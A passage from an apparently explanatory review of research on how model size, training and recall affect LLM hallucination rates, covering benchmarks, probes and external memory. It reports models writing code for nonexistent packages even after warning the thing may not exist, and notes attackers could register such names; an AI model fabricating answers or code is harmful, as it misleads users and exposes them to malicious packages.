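| DeepSeek V4 Flash, April | 284 billion | 37 | 96 | 60 | 62 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, July | 284 billion | 37 | 84 | 53 | 59 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | 43 | 94 | 53 | 55 |
| GLM-5.2 | 744 billion | 25 | 28 | 21 | 46 |
| GPT-5.5 | undisclosed | 57 | 86 | 37 | 39 |

GPT-5.5's hallucination rate is three times that of GLM-5.2, but there were fewer questions it couldn't answer correctly, so it gave wrong answers to less than twice as many questions as GLM-5.2. An answer from GPT-5.5 is also more trustworthy, because 61% of the answers it gave were right, compared with 54% for GLM-5.2. But a user who most wants to avoid being misled would do better with GLM-5.2, because it gave wrong answers to only 21% of the questions.

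The two DeepSeek models released together in April come closest in the table to a test of size. V4 Pro has more than five times as many parameters as V4 Flash. Its share of right answers was 6 points higher and its share of wrong answers 7 points lower. But its hallucination rate was only 2 points lower, so when it didn't have the right answer, it was about as likely to guess as V4 Flash.

The July version of V4 Flash has the same architecture, number of parameters and accuracy as the April version, but its hallucination rate was about 12 points lower, though still very high at 84%. Artificial Analysis remarks that the unchanged accuracy is consistent with the unchanged size. A model can therefore invent fewer answers without growing or losing accuracy.

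### The 2026 revision of the benchmark

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* replaced the original question set. It leaves out questions that had become too easy to separate the strongest models, so most models score lower. The earlier rates for DeepSeek, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 are therefore not comparable with the new ones. The revised set has 3,000 questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

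Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy on the revised test, at 68%, and an index of 46, so it must have answered about 22% of the questions wrongly, a hallucination rate of roughly 69%. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest index, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%, so it must have answered about 59% of the questions correctly and about 5% wrongly. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%.

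A current model can therefore have both high accuracy and a low hallucination rate, which the 2025 results had left in doubt. The difference between Carbon and Fable can't be attributed to size, because both are closed models and Artificial Analysis plots scores against parameter counts only for models with published weights.

The revised benchmark also counts towards a general ranking of models, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. According to Artificial Analysis, accuracy has a weight of 10% in the index and the hallucination rate a weight of 5%. Kalai and colleagues want this kind of change, because a general leaderboard now penalizes wrong answers. The size of the penalty depends on how much the model knows. If a model gets half of the questions right and abstains on the rest, one more guess raises its expected score only if the guess has more than a 50% chance of being right.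 If it gets a quarter right and abstains on the rest, the break-even point is 40%.

### Long answers in which larger models do better

*HalluHard* (2026) benchmarked models on conversations about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and code, and found that larger models within a family make fewer unsupported claims. The rate of unsupported claims fell from 85.1% for GPT-5-nano to 71.8% for GPT-5, and from 79.5% for Claude Haiku to 60% for Claude Opus. OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the sizes of these models, but they sell nano and Haiku as their small models.

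This seems to contradict AA-Omniscience, where Claude 4.5 Haiku had a hallucination rate of 26% and Claude 4.1 Opus about 48%. Most of the conflict disappears when both rates use a similar denominator. *HalluHard* measures the share of a model's claims that are unsupported, so declining questions doesn't improve a model's rate. On AA-Omniscience, Haiku got 16% of the questions right and about 22% wrong, so about 58% of the answers it gave were wrong. Opus got 36% right and about 31% wrong, so 46% of its answers were wrong. By this measure, Opus does better on both tests.

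The larger model therefore gave a higher ratio of true to false answers, while the smaller one more often declined to answer when it lacked the answer. The two tests may have used different versions of Claude, and short questions differ from long conversations, so the agreement between the results is only rough.

More generally, a rate that divides errors by answers given will fall as a model learns more facts, even if its behaviour stays the same. Suppose two models always answer, and one knows 20% of the facts and the other 50%. The first gives false answers 80% of the time and the second 50%, but both have a hallucination rate of 100% as AA-Omniscience defines it.

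### Requests that have no right answer

Another way around the denominator problem is to ask only for things that can't be provided, so that a model's knowledge doesn't change which questions count. In *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) wrote 270 programming requests that no code could satisfy as stated and gave them to 17 open models with between 6.7 and 671 billion parameters. Some requests were theoretically impossible, such as a program that shrinks every file without losing information. Others named a package (ready-made software that programmers can install) that nobody had published. The prompts did not mention that the model could refuse.

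A model could respond well by refusing or by correcting the request, for example by fixing a misspelled package name. If it wrote code that relied on something nonexistent or impossible, the response counted as a hallucination, even if the model added a warning. Across all models, 54% of responses were hallucinations and 31% were refusals. The 17 models wrongly refused only once in 1,547 responses to 91 similar requests that could be satisfied.

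| Parameters | All requests (%) | Theoretical impossibilities (%) | Plausible but nonexistent things (%) | Nonexistent npm and Rust packages (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion or fewer | 77 | 84 | 88 | 100 |
| 14 to 32 billion | 51 | 49 | 71 | 90 |
| 80 billion or more | 40 | 32 | 61 | 85 |

Larger models hallucinated less in every column, but by very different amounts. The rate for theoretical impossibilities fell from 84% to 32%. For packages in npm (JavaScript) and crates.io (Rust), two of the largest collections, it fell only from 100% to 85%. DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest model in the study, wrote code using the invented package in all 22 of these cases. In one, it gave installation instructions, configuration options and a security tip for dotenv-vault-lite, a package that does not exist. An attacker who registers such a name can get harmful code onto the computer of anyone who follows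 the instructions.

The difference fits the distinction between systematic and arbitrary facts. A model can apply a rule about compression to new requests, but no rule determines which package names people have registered. Rejecting a plausible but fictional name is the membership test that Guo and Li analysed, and it requires memory for each real name. The task is much easier when the name is visibly misspelled. Dasu and colleagues found that models invented code for a misspelled package name on 14% of requests, compared with 94% for a correctly spelled but fictional npm package.

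The overall trend with size is less secure than the table suggests, because the larger models also tend to be newer. All four of the smallest models date from 2023 or 2024, and all five of the largest from 2025 or 2026, so some of the improvement may come from two years of changes in training. Among the five models with 30 to 32 billion parameters, hallucination rates ranged from 29% for Gemma 4 to 68% for a version of Qwen that DeepSeek had trained to imitate its reasoning model R1. That 39-point range is slightly wider than the 37-point gap between the smallest and largest groups.

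The best-controlled comparison is between OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, which Dasu and colleagues describe as sharing a training recipe and differing mainly in size. The models have 21 billion and 117 billion parameters, and both hallucinated on 46% of the requests. The larger one hallucinated slightly less often on theoretical impossibilities (26% against 30%) and about as often on nonexistent things (80% against 79%). This is only one pair, and because both are mixture-of-experts models, the number of parameters they use on each token differs much less, at 3.6 and 5.1 billion. Still, the comparison suggests that a fivefold increase in total size can leave the overall hallucination rate unchanged when the training stays much the same.

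Hallucination rates also varied with the wording of the request. Requests framed as internal documentation led to hallucinations 64% of the time, and those framed as a learner's question 43% of the time. Each request had only one framing, so part of this gap may come from other differences between the requests. In 19% of the hallucinations, the model warned that the thing might not exist or the task might be impossible, and then wrote the code anyway. More knowledge would not necessarily help in those cases, since the model had already flagged the problem.

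### Errors that lead to more errors

In a long answer, one false statement can lead to others. If a model invents a university for someone, it then predicts that person's degree and supervisor from text that includes the invented university. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) tested whether this effect grows with model size. Eleven models from three families, ranging from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, wrote long factual answers. Chakrabarti then checked the individual claims and estimated how the share of unsupported ones changed from the start of an answer to its end.

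Larger models started with a smaller share of unsupported claims, but that share generally rose by a larger percentage than it did in smaller models. The table shows results for three of the Qwen3 models on one set of prompts, LongFact++. The last column combines Chakrabarti's estimates of the starting rate and the relative rise.

| Qwen3 model | Unsupported at the start (%) | Relative rise (%) | Unsupported at the end (%) |
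|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 63.0 | 13.9 | 72 |
| 4 billion | 26.5 | 86.6 | 49 |
| 32 billion | 11.1 | 152.8 | 28 |

In Chakrabarti's figures, the share of supported claims over whole answers rose from 37.1% for the smallest Qwen3 model to 75.2% for the largest. The largest model was also more accurate at the end of an answer than the smallest was at the beginning. These figures don't support his conclusion that bigger models are less reliable, in the ordinary sense of the word. His claim about decline within an answer also depends on using a relative measure. In percentage points, the error rate rose by 9 for the smallest model, 23 for the middle one and 17 for the largest.

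A relative measure also favours small models because it limits how much they can appear to degrade. The paper's most striking figure is a 39-fold increase in degradation, from 5.8% in the smaller model to 229.6% in the larger one, on a different set of prompts. The smaller model started with 90.1% of its claims unsupported, so even if every claim had become unsupported, its rate would have risen by only about 11% of its starting value.

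The same problem affects his measure of how errors follow one another. In the smallest Qwen3 model, an unsupported claim was 1.08 times as likely after another unsupported claim as after a supported one. In the model with 8 billion parameters, the ratio was 1.71, so one error was a stronger predictor of the next. But the chance of an unsupported claim after a supported one fell from 74% to 29%, so the chance after an unsupported one also fell, from about 80% to about 50%.

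Chakrabarti also intervened while the models were generating answers. A stronger model assigned probabilities to each possible next word, and where the two models' probabilities diverged sharply, he made the weaker model less likely to choose the words with the most unusual differences. This reduced the rate of unsupported claims in the rest of the answer by 35% to 74% in six models, without changing their parameters. The choice of words during an answer therefore affects how many errors follow. But the intervention relied on the stronger model's information, so the result doesn't show that the weaker models could have avoided those errors alone.

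### How the results fit together

The studies disagree less once they are set out by what each one counted.

| Study | Errors as a share of | What happened in larger models |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | all questions, chosen for their misconceptions | errors rose among the models of 2021 |
| Zhou and colleagues | all questions | right and wrong answers both rose as avoidance fell |
| Jackson and colleagues | questions not answered correctly | no consistent change |
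| *HalluHard* | claims made | errors fell |
| Dasu and colleagues | impossible requests | errors fell a lot for broken rules and little for invented packages |
| Chakrabarti | claims in long answers | errors fell overall but rose faster, in relative terms, within an answer |

When the rate of invented answers is calculated over a set that includes questions a model can answer, greater knowledge lowers the rate unless the model also abstains less, as larger models did in the study by Zhou and colleagues. When the rate covers only questions the model failed to answer correctly, the effect of size largely disappears. *Refusing the Impossible* is the exception. None of its questions can be answered correctly by recalling the requested fact, yet larger models still did better. Most of that improvement came on requests that broke a general rule. Size helped much less with requests for birthdays,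 book titles and package names, where no such rule exists.

Error rates also depend on whether models can abstain. If a test requires an answer to every question, the error rate is 100% minus the accuracy, so anything that raises accuracy lowers errors. Allowing abstention makes a difference only if the model abstains. The AA-Omniscience prompt invites models to abstain, but the DeepSeek models of April 2026 still answered nearly every question. In *Refusing the Impossible*, models could abstain but weren't told so, which may be why even models that noticed a problem went on to write the code.

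### Why companies' models can't isolate the objective

GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro are both large, and the one with fewer parameters has by far the lower hallucination rate. This gap may not be due to different training objectives, because the companies also used different training text. V4 Pro also recalled far more of the facts on the test, so the two models were guessing or abstaining on different questions.

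The pretraining objective hardly varies in these comparisons, so they can't show what a different objective would have done. The models differ more in post-training, which combines example answers, rewards and instructions, and which companies rarely describe in full. The two versions of V4 Flash have the same architecture and size, so something in the later training changed the hallucination rate. It could have been a penalty for wrong answers, new examples of abstention or a side effect of training for other tasks.

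Companies may also choose a model's post-training to suit its size. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a small model with little knowledge but a low hallucination rate is useful for deciding when to call a search tool. If a developer trained small models for that purpose and large ones to answer directly, size would correlate with guessing for reasons unrelated to capacity. Some leaderboard entries may also combine more than one network. Jackson and colleagues list one as Claude Fable 5 with "Opus 4.8 Fallback", which suggests that another model could supply some of the replies.

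To separate the effects of model size and training objective, researchers would need to train models of several sizes on the same text, then post-train each size under several scoring rules. Wei and colleagues did part of this by training three sizes of Qwen2.5 with the same three-way reward. No company has published the same experiment for models the size of GPT-5.5 or DeepSeek V4 Pro.

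## Facts a model has stored but does not produce

A model can answer a question wrongly even when the fact is stored in its parameters. This happened in Allen-Zhu and Li's small networks when the training text didn't vary its wording. If large models often fail in this way, adding parameters is the wrong remedy for many of their errors. Training could raise accuracy without adding facts, by making stored ones easier to recall.

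### Ten questions about each fact

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tried to distinguish missing facts (empty shelves) from inaccessible ones (lost keys). They took 2,150 facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles and used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write ten questions about each. Each of 13 models answered every question eight times and passed a question if more than half of its gradable answers were correct.

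One of their example facts is that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. To test whether a model has encoded such a fact, they give it the original passage up to the answer and ask it to continue. In a second version, a question replaces the unfinished sentence. They count a fact as encoded if the model answers correctly in either version. The model has to answer immediately, because with time to reason it might work out a fact it had never stored.

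Knowing a fact requires passing four questions without the passage. Two are direct, such as where Oasis played its first show, and two are reverse, such as which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk. One question of each pair stays close to the wording of the passage and the other is more conversational. The remaining four questions are multiple-choice versions of these. Calderon and colleagues ran the tests with and without "thinking", the reasoning that a model writes before its answer, and sorted the facts into five profiles:

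- Encoding failure: the model can't complete the passage about Oasis, and it doesn't pass all four questions even with thinking.
- Recall failure: it completes the passage but doesn't pass all four questions, even with thinking.
- Direct recall: it completes the passage and passes all four questions without thinking.
- Recall with thinking: it completes the passage but passes all four questions only with thinking.
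- Inference without encoding: it can't complete the passage, but with thinking it passes all four questions. It might reason, for instance, that Oasis came from Manchester and that the Boardwalk was a Manchester club where new bands played.

### What larger models store and recall

The table gives results for seven of the models, as percentages of all the facts tested.

| Model | Encoded | Recalled directly | Recalled only with thinking | Encoded but not recalled |
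|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1 | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5 | 95.3 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.1 | 56.6 | 17.9 | 17.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4 | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 63.8 | 23.6 | 7.4 | 32.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 42.9 | 10.4 | 3.6 | 28.9 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 14.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 |

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 had encoded 95–98% of the facts but directly recalled only 62–72%, so 26–34% were encoded but could not be recalled directly. Thinking reduced this share to 11–12%. The true share is slightly higher, because a model that thinks sometimes fails to recall a fact it could recall directly, and the profiles omit these failures.

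In the Gemma 3 family, encoding failures fell from 85% of facts in the 1-billion-parameter model to 23% in the 27-billion-parameter model. Recall failures rose from 13% to 58% of the facts that the models failed to produce. Calderon and colleagues conclude that making a model larger increases what it stores but does not necessarily improve its recall.

Recall also appears to have improved with model size, based on the paper's own figures. A model can only fail to recall facts it has encoded, so recall failures can become more common simply because the model has encoded more. The smallest Gemma model directly recalled 6% of the facts it had encoded, the next two 24% and 37%, and the largest 47%. Larger models in this family therefore stored more facts and recalled a larger share of them. This supports the size claim more strongly than the paper's conclusion does, although the larger models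 may also have been trained on more text.

Rare facts were harder to recall even when a model had encoded them. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most-viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 94.5% from the least-viewed fifth. It directly recalled 84.6% of the encoded facts from the popular pages and 63.3% from the unpopular ones. Kandpal and colleagues had found that models do badly on facts that few documents mention, and this result suggests that such facts are not always missing from the model.

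### The reversal curse

Reverse questions cause many of the recall failures. Berglund and colleagues had earlier found that models trained on statements of the form "A is B" often can't answer "What is B?", a failure known as the reversal curse. For example, a model may answer correctly when asked where Oasis first played but not when asked which band first played at the Boardwalk.

The pretraining objective is a likely explanation. A model learns to predict each word from the words before it, so a sentence that begins with Oasis and ends with the Boardwalk teaches it to name the club when given the band, but not the reverse. Other documents probably state a famous fact in the opposite order, but a rare fact may appear in only one order. Researchers still disagree about the cause. In Calderon and colleagues' review of the debate, some blame next-word prediction itself, and others blame the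 dynamics of training or an imbalance in the data.

GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 82.9% of the facts it had encoded and both reverse questions for 74%. But when the questions offered four possible answers, reverse questions were easier than direct ones for nine of the 13 models and about equally hard for the other four. Calderon and colleagues infer that the models have learned the association in both directions but can't always retrieve it.

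Alternatively, the model may have stored the fact in only one direction. If the options include Oasis, the model can start from the band and check whether it leads to the Boardwalk, which is the direction it learned. This would fit Lu and colleagues' finding that networks needed as much memory for a fact and its reverse as for two unrelated facts. In that case, the objective creates the problem, and a larger model could reduce it by also storing the reverse, provided the training text contains it.

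### How much of the gap comes from the test

The test makes encoding easier to demonstrate than knowledge, because a model needs to pass only one of two tasks to show encoding but all four questions to show knowledge. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of passing each test, with or without the passage, and the results are independent. It will pass at least one encoding task 99% of the time and all four questions 66% of the time. The profiles would then show a 33-point gap between encoding and knowledge, even though the model was equally likely to pass every test.

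Results for the same fact are not independent, so the true effect is smaller, but still large. GPT-5 failed to directly recall 35% of its encoded facts under the four-question rule. It would have failed on 17% if it had needed to pass only the two direct questions, so about half of its recall failures depend on also requiring the reverse questions. Calderon and colleagues tried stricter and looser pass marks for each question, and their main conclusions held, but they didn't test the effect of requiring all four this way.

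The encoding tasks also provide much more context, with a median of about 100 words. For example, the passage used to test whether a model knows the bassist of the Scottish band Love and Money first gives the names and instruments of three founders. The ordinary question leaves out these names. The extra details might help a model recall a stored fact or guess the answer. Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude answers that were easy to guess, and Gemma 3 1B passed an encoding task for only 14% of facts, so the passages don't usually make the answer easy to guess. A much stronger model might still guess more of the answers.

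The choice of facts matters most for the claim about size. Calderon and colleagues chose facts they expected models to have encoded, so that they could also test small models. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a model with 7 billion parameters could hold all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and textbooks. As that estimate would suggest, some of the largest models have encoded nearly everything in a sample from Wikipedia's opening paragraphs, but this doesn't mean that they have room for everything else.

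GPT-5 did far worse on rarer facts, scoring 17% on the most obscure tier of Li's *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* and 39% on AA-Omniscience. These tests measure only a model's answers, so GPT-5 may have stored some of the facts it missed, but it probably never stored many of them. If it had stored 95% of the facts in AA-Omniscience, it would have failed to produce more than half of those. Calderon and colleagues' claim that recall is now the main bottleneck holds for prominent facts in the strongest models, but they have not shown it for obscure ones.

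### How reasoning helps a model recall a fact

By thinking before they answered, models trained to reason recovered 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly, and at most about 20% of the facts they had not encoded. These models also gave the correct answer more consistently across eight attempts, so thinking did more than increase the variety of their guesses. Gemma 3 27B, which was only told to reason step by step, recovered about 21% of its encoded but unrecalled facts, and its answers became less consistent.

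Reasoning can help a model produce a fact it has stored, but many of Li's questions concern facts that most models have probably not stored. This may explain why reasoning added an average of only 2.3 points on Li's questions.

Reasoning can also help with questions that have no steps to work through, though it is less obvious why. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested three models with reasoning switched on and off, so the stored facts stayed the same. They drew up to 100 answers to each question and counted the questions with at least one correct answer. Reasoning raised this count for every model, and nearly doubled it for Qwen3-32B on a corrected subset of SimpleQA. Some of those correct answers could be lucky guesses, but reasoning also improved accuracy on a single attempt.

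Part of the benefit of reasoning came from the extra computation. Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. Although this text contained no information, accuracy rose from 20.6% to 26.2% on the SimpleQA subset and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions, a set of questions built from Wikidata. Writing the sentence once helped less. On the SimpleQA subset, the benefit declined after about 2,048 tokens of filler.

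The other part of the benefit came from recalling related facts. Asked for the tenth king of Nepal, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the wrong name when it answered immediately, but with reasoning it listed the kings in order and reached the right one, Birendra. Gekhman and colleagues then switched reasoning off and gave the model the list without the statement that revealed the answer. The model answered correctly again, but when they replaced the list with filler of the same length, it named the seventh king. Across both question sets, short lists of recalled facts recovered most of the benefit of reasoning.

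A model can also invent the related facts. On the SimpleQA subset, its final answer was right 41.4% of the time when every checked fact in its reasoning was true, and 26.4% of the time when at least one was false. Hard questions probably lead to both false facts and wrong answers, but a smaller difference remained when Gekhman and colleagues compared attempts at the same question. When they simulated using only the attempts whose recalled facts were all correct, accuracy rose from 27.9% to 31.3%.

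Training can teach a model to make better use of this process. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, tested four reasoning models on closed-book questions and found that the models reason best about facts only when prompted to think step by step, and that reinforcement learning with checkable answers can improve recall. The earlier reward experiments mainly changed how often models abstained, and raised closed-book accuracy by only a few points. Ma and Hewitt's result suggests that the training signal can also raise accuracy at a fixed model size, as long as the facts are already in the parameters.

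### Answers that a model ranks first but never gives

Another way to look for unspoken facts is to examine the model's internal activity. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, did this with Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B. They asked about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, and drew 1,000 answers to each. If the correct answer never came up, they added it to the list. They then measured how well different methods ranked the answers, using

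$$K = \frac{\text{pairs in which the correct answer scores higher}}{\text{all pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer}}.$$

For example, they asked Gemma which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. The list contained two correct answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, so there were eight pairs of a correct and a wrong answer. Gemma was more likely to write the correct answer than the wrong one in only three of those pairs. It gave a probability of 76% to "BMW", which makes an engine called the B58.

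A second method is to ask the model whether a proposed answer is true and measure the probability that it replies "True". Kadavath and colleagues used this method in 2022 to study whether models can judge their own answers. The method ranked five of the eight pairs correctly in the Volvo example, and it did better in every comparison than the probability of the model writing each answer. These models were therefore better at judging an answer than at producing one.

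The third method was a probe, a simple classifier that Gekhman and colleagues trained to predict from the model's internal activity whether an answer was correct. It got all eight pairs right. Averaged over the three models, $K$ was 40% higher with the probe than with the best of the other methods, but the gain varied from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. All three models have between 7 and 9 billion parameters, so size is unlikely to explain why the gain varied so much. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that differences in training data, methods or architecture might explain it.

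In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one, although the model had not produced that answer in 1,000 attempts. The probe was trained on correct answers that the model had given as its first choice and wrong answers that came from more random sampling. This makes the result more convincing, because a probe that had only learned to favour answers the model was likely to give would have ranked these answers low.

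This hidden knowledge could add only a limited amount of accuracy. The models' first choices were right 21.2% of the time on average. Using the probe to choose among the 1,000 answers raised this to 23.7%, and adding the correct answer to the list whenever it was missing raised it to 32.0%. A better probe might find more, but many of the remaining errors could involve facts that the models had never stored.

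### Facts that a model can state but fails to use

A model can also answer a question about a fact correctly and then ignore that fact in a harder question. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) paired scientists with similar careers and wrote descriptions that fitted both, except for one detail that ruled one out. They give the example of choosing whether Enrico Fermi or Albert Einstein is the physicist who made major contributions to modern physics but did not formulate special relativity. The answer is Fermi, but the mention of relativity may lead a model to choose Einstein.

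Error rates on 2,925 such questions ranged from 2.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 37.2% for DeepSeek V3.2 without reasoning. Hu and colleagues also asked separately about the deciding detail for each scientist. With little thinking, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the wrong scientist on 23.9% of the questions. In 61% of those errors, it had answered both separate questions correctly. When the prompt included full profiles of the two scientists, no model had an error rate above 3.4%.

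Storing more facts would not correct such errors, since the model can already state the facts it needs. More thinking often helped, cutting Claude's error rate to 6.2%, but Gemini's rose from 2.5% to 3.1%.

Hu and colleagues attribute the errors to the pretraining data. In their mathematical model, a language model follows a misleading association if it was common enough in the training text compared with the correct one. The proof assumes that the deciding detail in the prompt does not itself shift the balance between the two candidates, which is close to assuming the failure they want to explain. They also could not count the associations, because the companies don't release their training data. Every model made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous one, so a simple preference for famous people doesn't explain the results.

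This study supports the claim about the training objective only indirectly. Pretraining rewards a model for reproducing common associations, but Hu and colleagues did not vary the objective. They also required the models to choose one of two names, so the results don't show whether a model would have abstained if allowed to.

### Familiar names and the decision to abstain

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found that models have an internal signal that distinguishes questions about familiar people from questions about unfamiliar people, even though the questions look much alike. They studied Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters using sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity into many signals, only a few of which are active at once.

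The questions covered basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model gave at least two correct details about it, and as unknown if every detail it gave was wrong. Some signals were active almost only for known names, such as LeBron James, and others almost only for unknown ones, such as an invented player called Wilson Brown. The same signals worked across all four categories. The signal for known names responded to the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine", and the signal for unknown names responded to "Turquoise Submarine", an invented Beatles song.

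Ferrando and colleagues then tested how changing the signals affected the model's answers. When they strengthened the signal for unknown names in the smaller Gemma model, it declined nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names, and it could even decline a question about a well-known player. When they removed that signal, it declined far fewer questions. Strengthening the signal for known names made the model decline slightly less often and invent details about Wilson Brown. The effects were similar but weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

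They had found the signals in the base model, before any training to abstain. This suggests that pretraining teaches a model to distinguish familiar names from unfamiliar ones, and that post-training links this distinction to abstaining. That would help explain how Wei and colleagues reduced errors so much without changing a model's size. Even a model with 2 billion parameters had a usable signal, which supports the weak objective claim that training determines whether a model guesses.

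Anthropic has described a similar mechanism. According to a commentary on its *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), the model strongly tends to refuse by default, but a strong signal for a known entity can override this tendency.

A model can, however, recognise a name without having stored the requested fact. It may recognise a politician and have stored which office she held, but not her birthday. If the familiar name keeps the model from abstaining, it will guess a date. A larger model might have stored the birthday, and better training might teach the smaller one to abstain when it lacks the date, even if it recognises the person.

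## Small models and models that keep facts outside their main weights

If a small model makes mistakes because it has too little room for facts, storing facts outside its main weights should raise its accuracy, even if those weights stay the same size. Any false answers it still generates when it has access to the facts must have another cause. Researchers have tried several kinds of added storage, from a search engine to large tables of extra parameters.

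### Good at reasoning, bad at trivia

With its phi models, Microsoft tried to improve the performance of small networks by choosing their training text carefully. The *Phi-3 Technical Report* (2024) describes phi-3-mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters and was trained on heavily filtered web pages and text written by other language models. The table gives some of the scores, in percent, from Microsoft's comparison of the phi-3 models with others of the time.

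| Model | Parameters | MMLU (exam questions) | GSM8K (school mathematics) | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 3.8 billion | 68.8 | 82.5 | 64.0 |
| Phi-3-small | 7 billion | 75.7 | 89.6 | 58.1 |
| Phi-3-medium | 14 billion | 78.0 | 91.0 | 73.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 7 billion | 61.7 | 46.4 | 75.2 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 45 billion | 70.5 | 64.7 | 82.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | undisclosed | 71.4 | 78.1 | 85.8 |

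Phi-3-mini came close to GPT-3.5 on exam questions and beat it at school mathematics, but scored 22 points lower on trivia. Microsoft's researchers attributed the trivia gap to the model being too small to store much factual knowledge.

The Phi-3 models' scores suggest that size only partly explains their weak recall of facts. Phi-3-small has about as many parameters as Mistral 7B, yet it scored 14 points higher on MMLU and 17 points lower on TriviaQA. Phi-3-medium has twice as many parameters as Mistral 7B and still did slightly worse on TriviaQA. The training text probably accounts for much of this. Microsoft removed some facts from it, such as the result of a Premier League match on a particular day, to leave more capacity for reasoning. Size still mattered within the family. Phi-3-medium trained on the same data as phi-3-mini, for slightly longer, and scored 10 points higher on TriviaQA.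 Phi-3-small scored below the smaller phi-3-mini, but it also had a different tokenizer and extra multilingual text.

Newer small models show much the same contrast. For example, Nemotron Nano 9B v2 (2025) scored lower than Llama 3.1 8B (2024) on Li's questions about obscure facts. Phi-4's developers dealt with this weakness by training the model to decline questions it could not answer.

### The proposal to separate reasoning from facts

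Several groups have concluded that small models should not be trained to memorise many facts. The Phi-3 Technical Report proposes adding a search engine. In its example, phi-3-mini answered a question about the Winter Olympics incorrectly without search and correctly with it, but the report gives no benchmark scores for the combination.

*Pretraining with hierarchical memories* (Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues at Apple, 2025) argues that an assistant on a phone doesn't need to keep Albert Einstein's date of birth permanently in its fast memory. It proposes a small model that holds common knowledge and the ability to reason, and fetches extra parameters for rarer facts. *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues at Cornell, 2025) instead proposes storing facts in a database that people can inspect and correct.

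All of these proposals give the small model some knowledge. In Zhao and colleagues' example, the model's parameters should hold the general fact that Napoleon had a mother and was born somewhere on some date, while the database should hold his mother's name and the place and date of his birth.

### Giving a small model documents

The simplest way to add storage is retrieval-augmented generation, which finds a relevant document and puts it in the prompt. In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) tested this method on ten models from the GPT-Neo, OPT and GPT-3 families. For the test, they built PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions about facts such as a person's occupation or a film's director, and measured each subject's popularity by its Wikipedia page views. A retrieval program chose one Wikipedia paragraph to add to the prompt for each question.

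Size made little difference when models answered the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects from memory. GPT-Neo models with 6 and 20 billion parameters got about 15% and 16% right, and the much larger GPT-3 davinci-003 got 19%. When GPT-Neo 2.7B received a paragraph with each question, it beat davinci-003 answering from memory. The small model could apparently answer the questions when it had the text, so it probably failed without it mainly because it hadn't stored the facts.

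For popular subjects, retrieved documents helped the larger models little and sometimes hurt. Over all of PopQA, the retrieved paragraph turned 17% of davinci-003's answers from wrong to right and 10% from right to wrong. In the cases that went from right to wrong, the paragraph contained the correct answer only 14% of the time. The model had answered these questions correctly without the paragraph, so a lack of stored knowledge doesn't explain the errors. Mallen and colleagues reduced the harm by leaving out the documents when a subject's popularity passed a threshold. The best version of this method reached 46.5% accuracy, 5.3 points above the best method that treated all questions the same way.

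Giving documents to small models has also had mixed results in more recent studies. Pouransari and colleagues gave passages to their own models, which had 160 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Wikipedia passages raised the average score by 2 to 3 points on seven tests that depend on specific knowledge, but passages from the web pages used in training slightly lowered it.

Zhao and colleagues gave four Wikipedia articles to a GPT-2 model with 355 million parameters. Its score at completing short factual statements rose from 28.4% to 75.8%, but when it wrote biographies, the share of supported facts rose only from 15.2% to 20.1%. The first gain may be overstated because the 28.4% matches the score of OpenAI's original GPT-2, and a version that Zhao and colleagues trained on Wikipedia scored 44.9% without any documents.

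### Memory layers

Other designs add storage inside the network instead of adding documents to the question. In *Memory Layers at Scale*, a paper from Meta, Berges, Oğuz and colleagues (2024) replaced up to three of a network's feed-forward layers with a shared table of keys and values. Each key and value is a list of numbers that the model learns through ordinary next-word training.

At each token, the network computes another list of numbers, the query $q$, and finds the few keys most similar to it. The layer's output is a weighted average of the matching values:

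$$y = \sum_{i \in I} s_i v_i, \qquad s = \text{softmax}(K_I\,q).$$

Here $I$ is the set of selected entries, $K_I$ contains their keys, and the softmax turns the similarities into weights that sum to one. For example, after the words "Dante was born in", the query might match entries that training has linked to Dante's birthplace.

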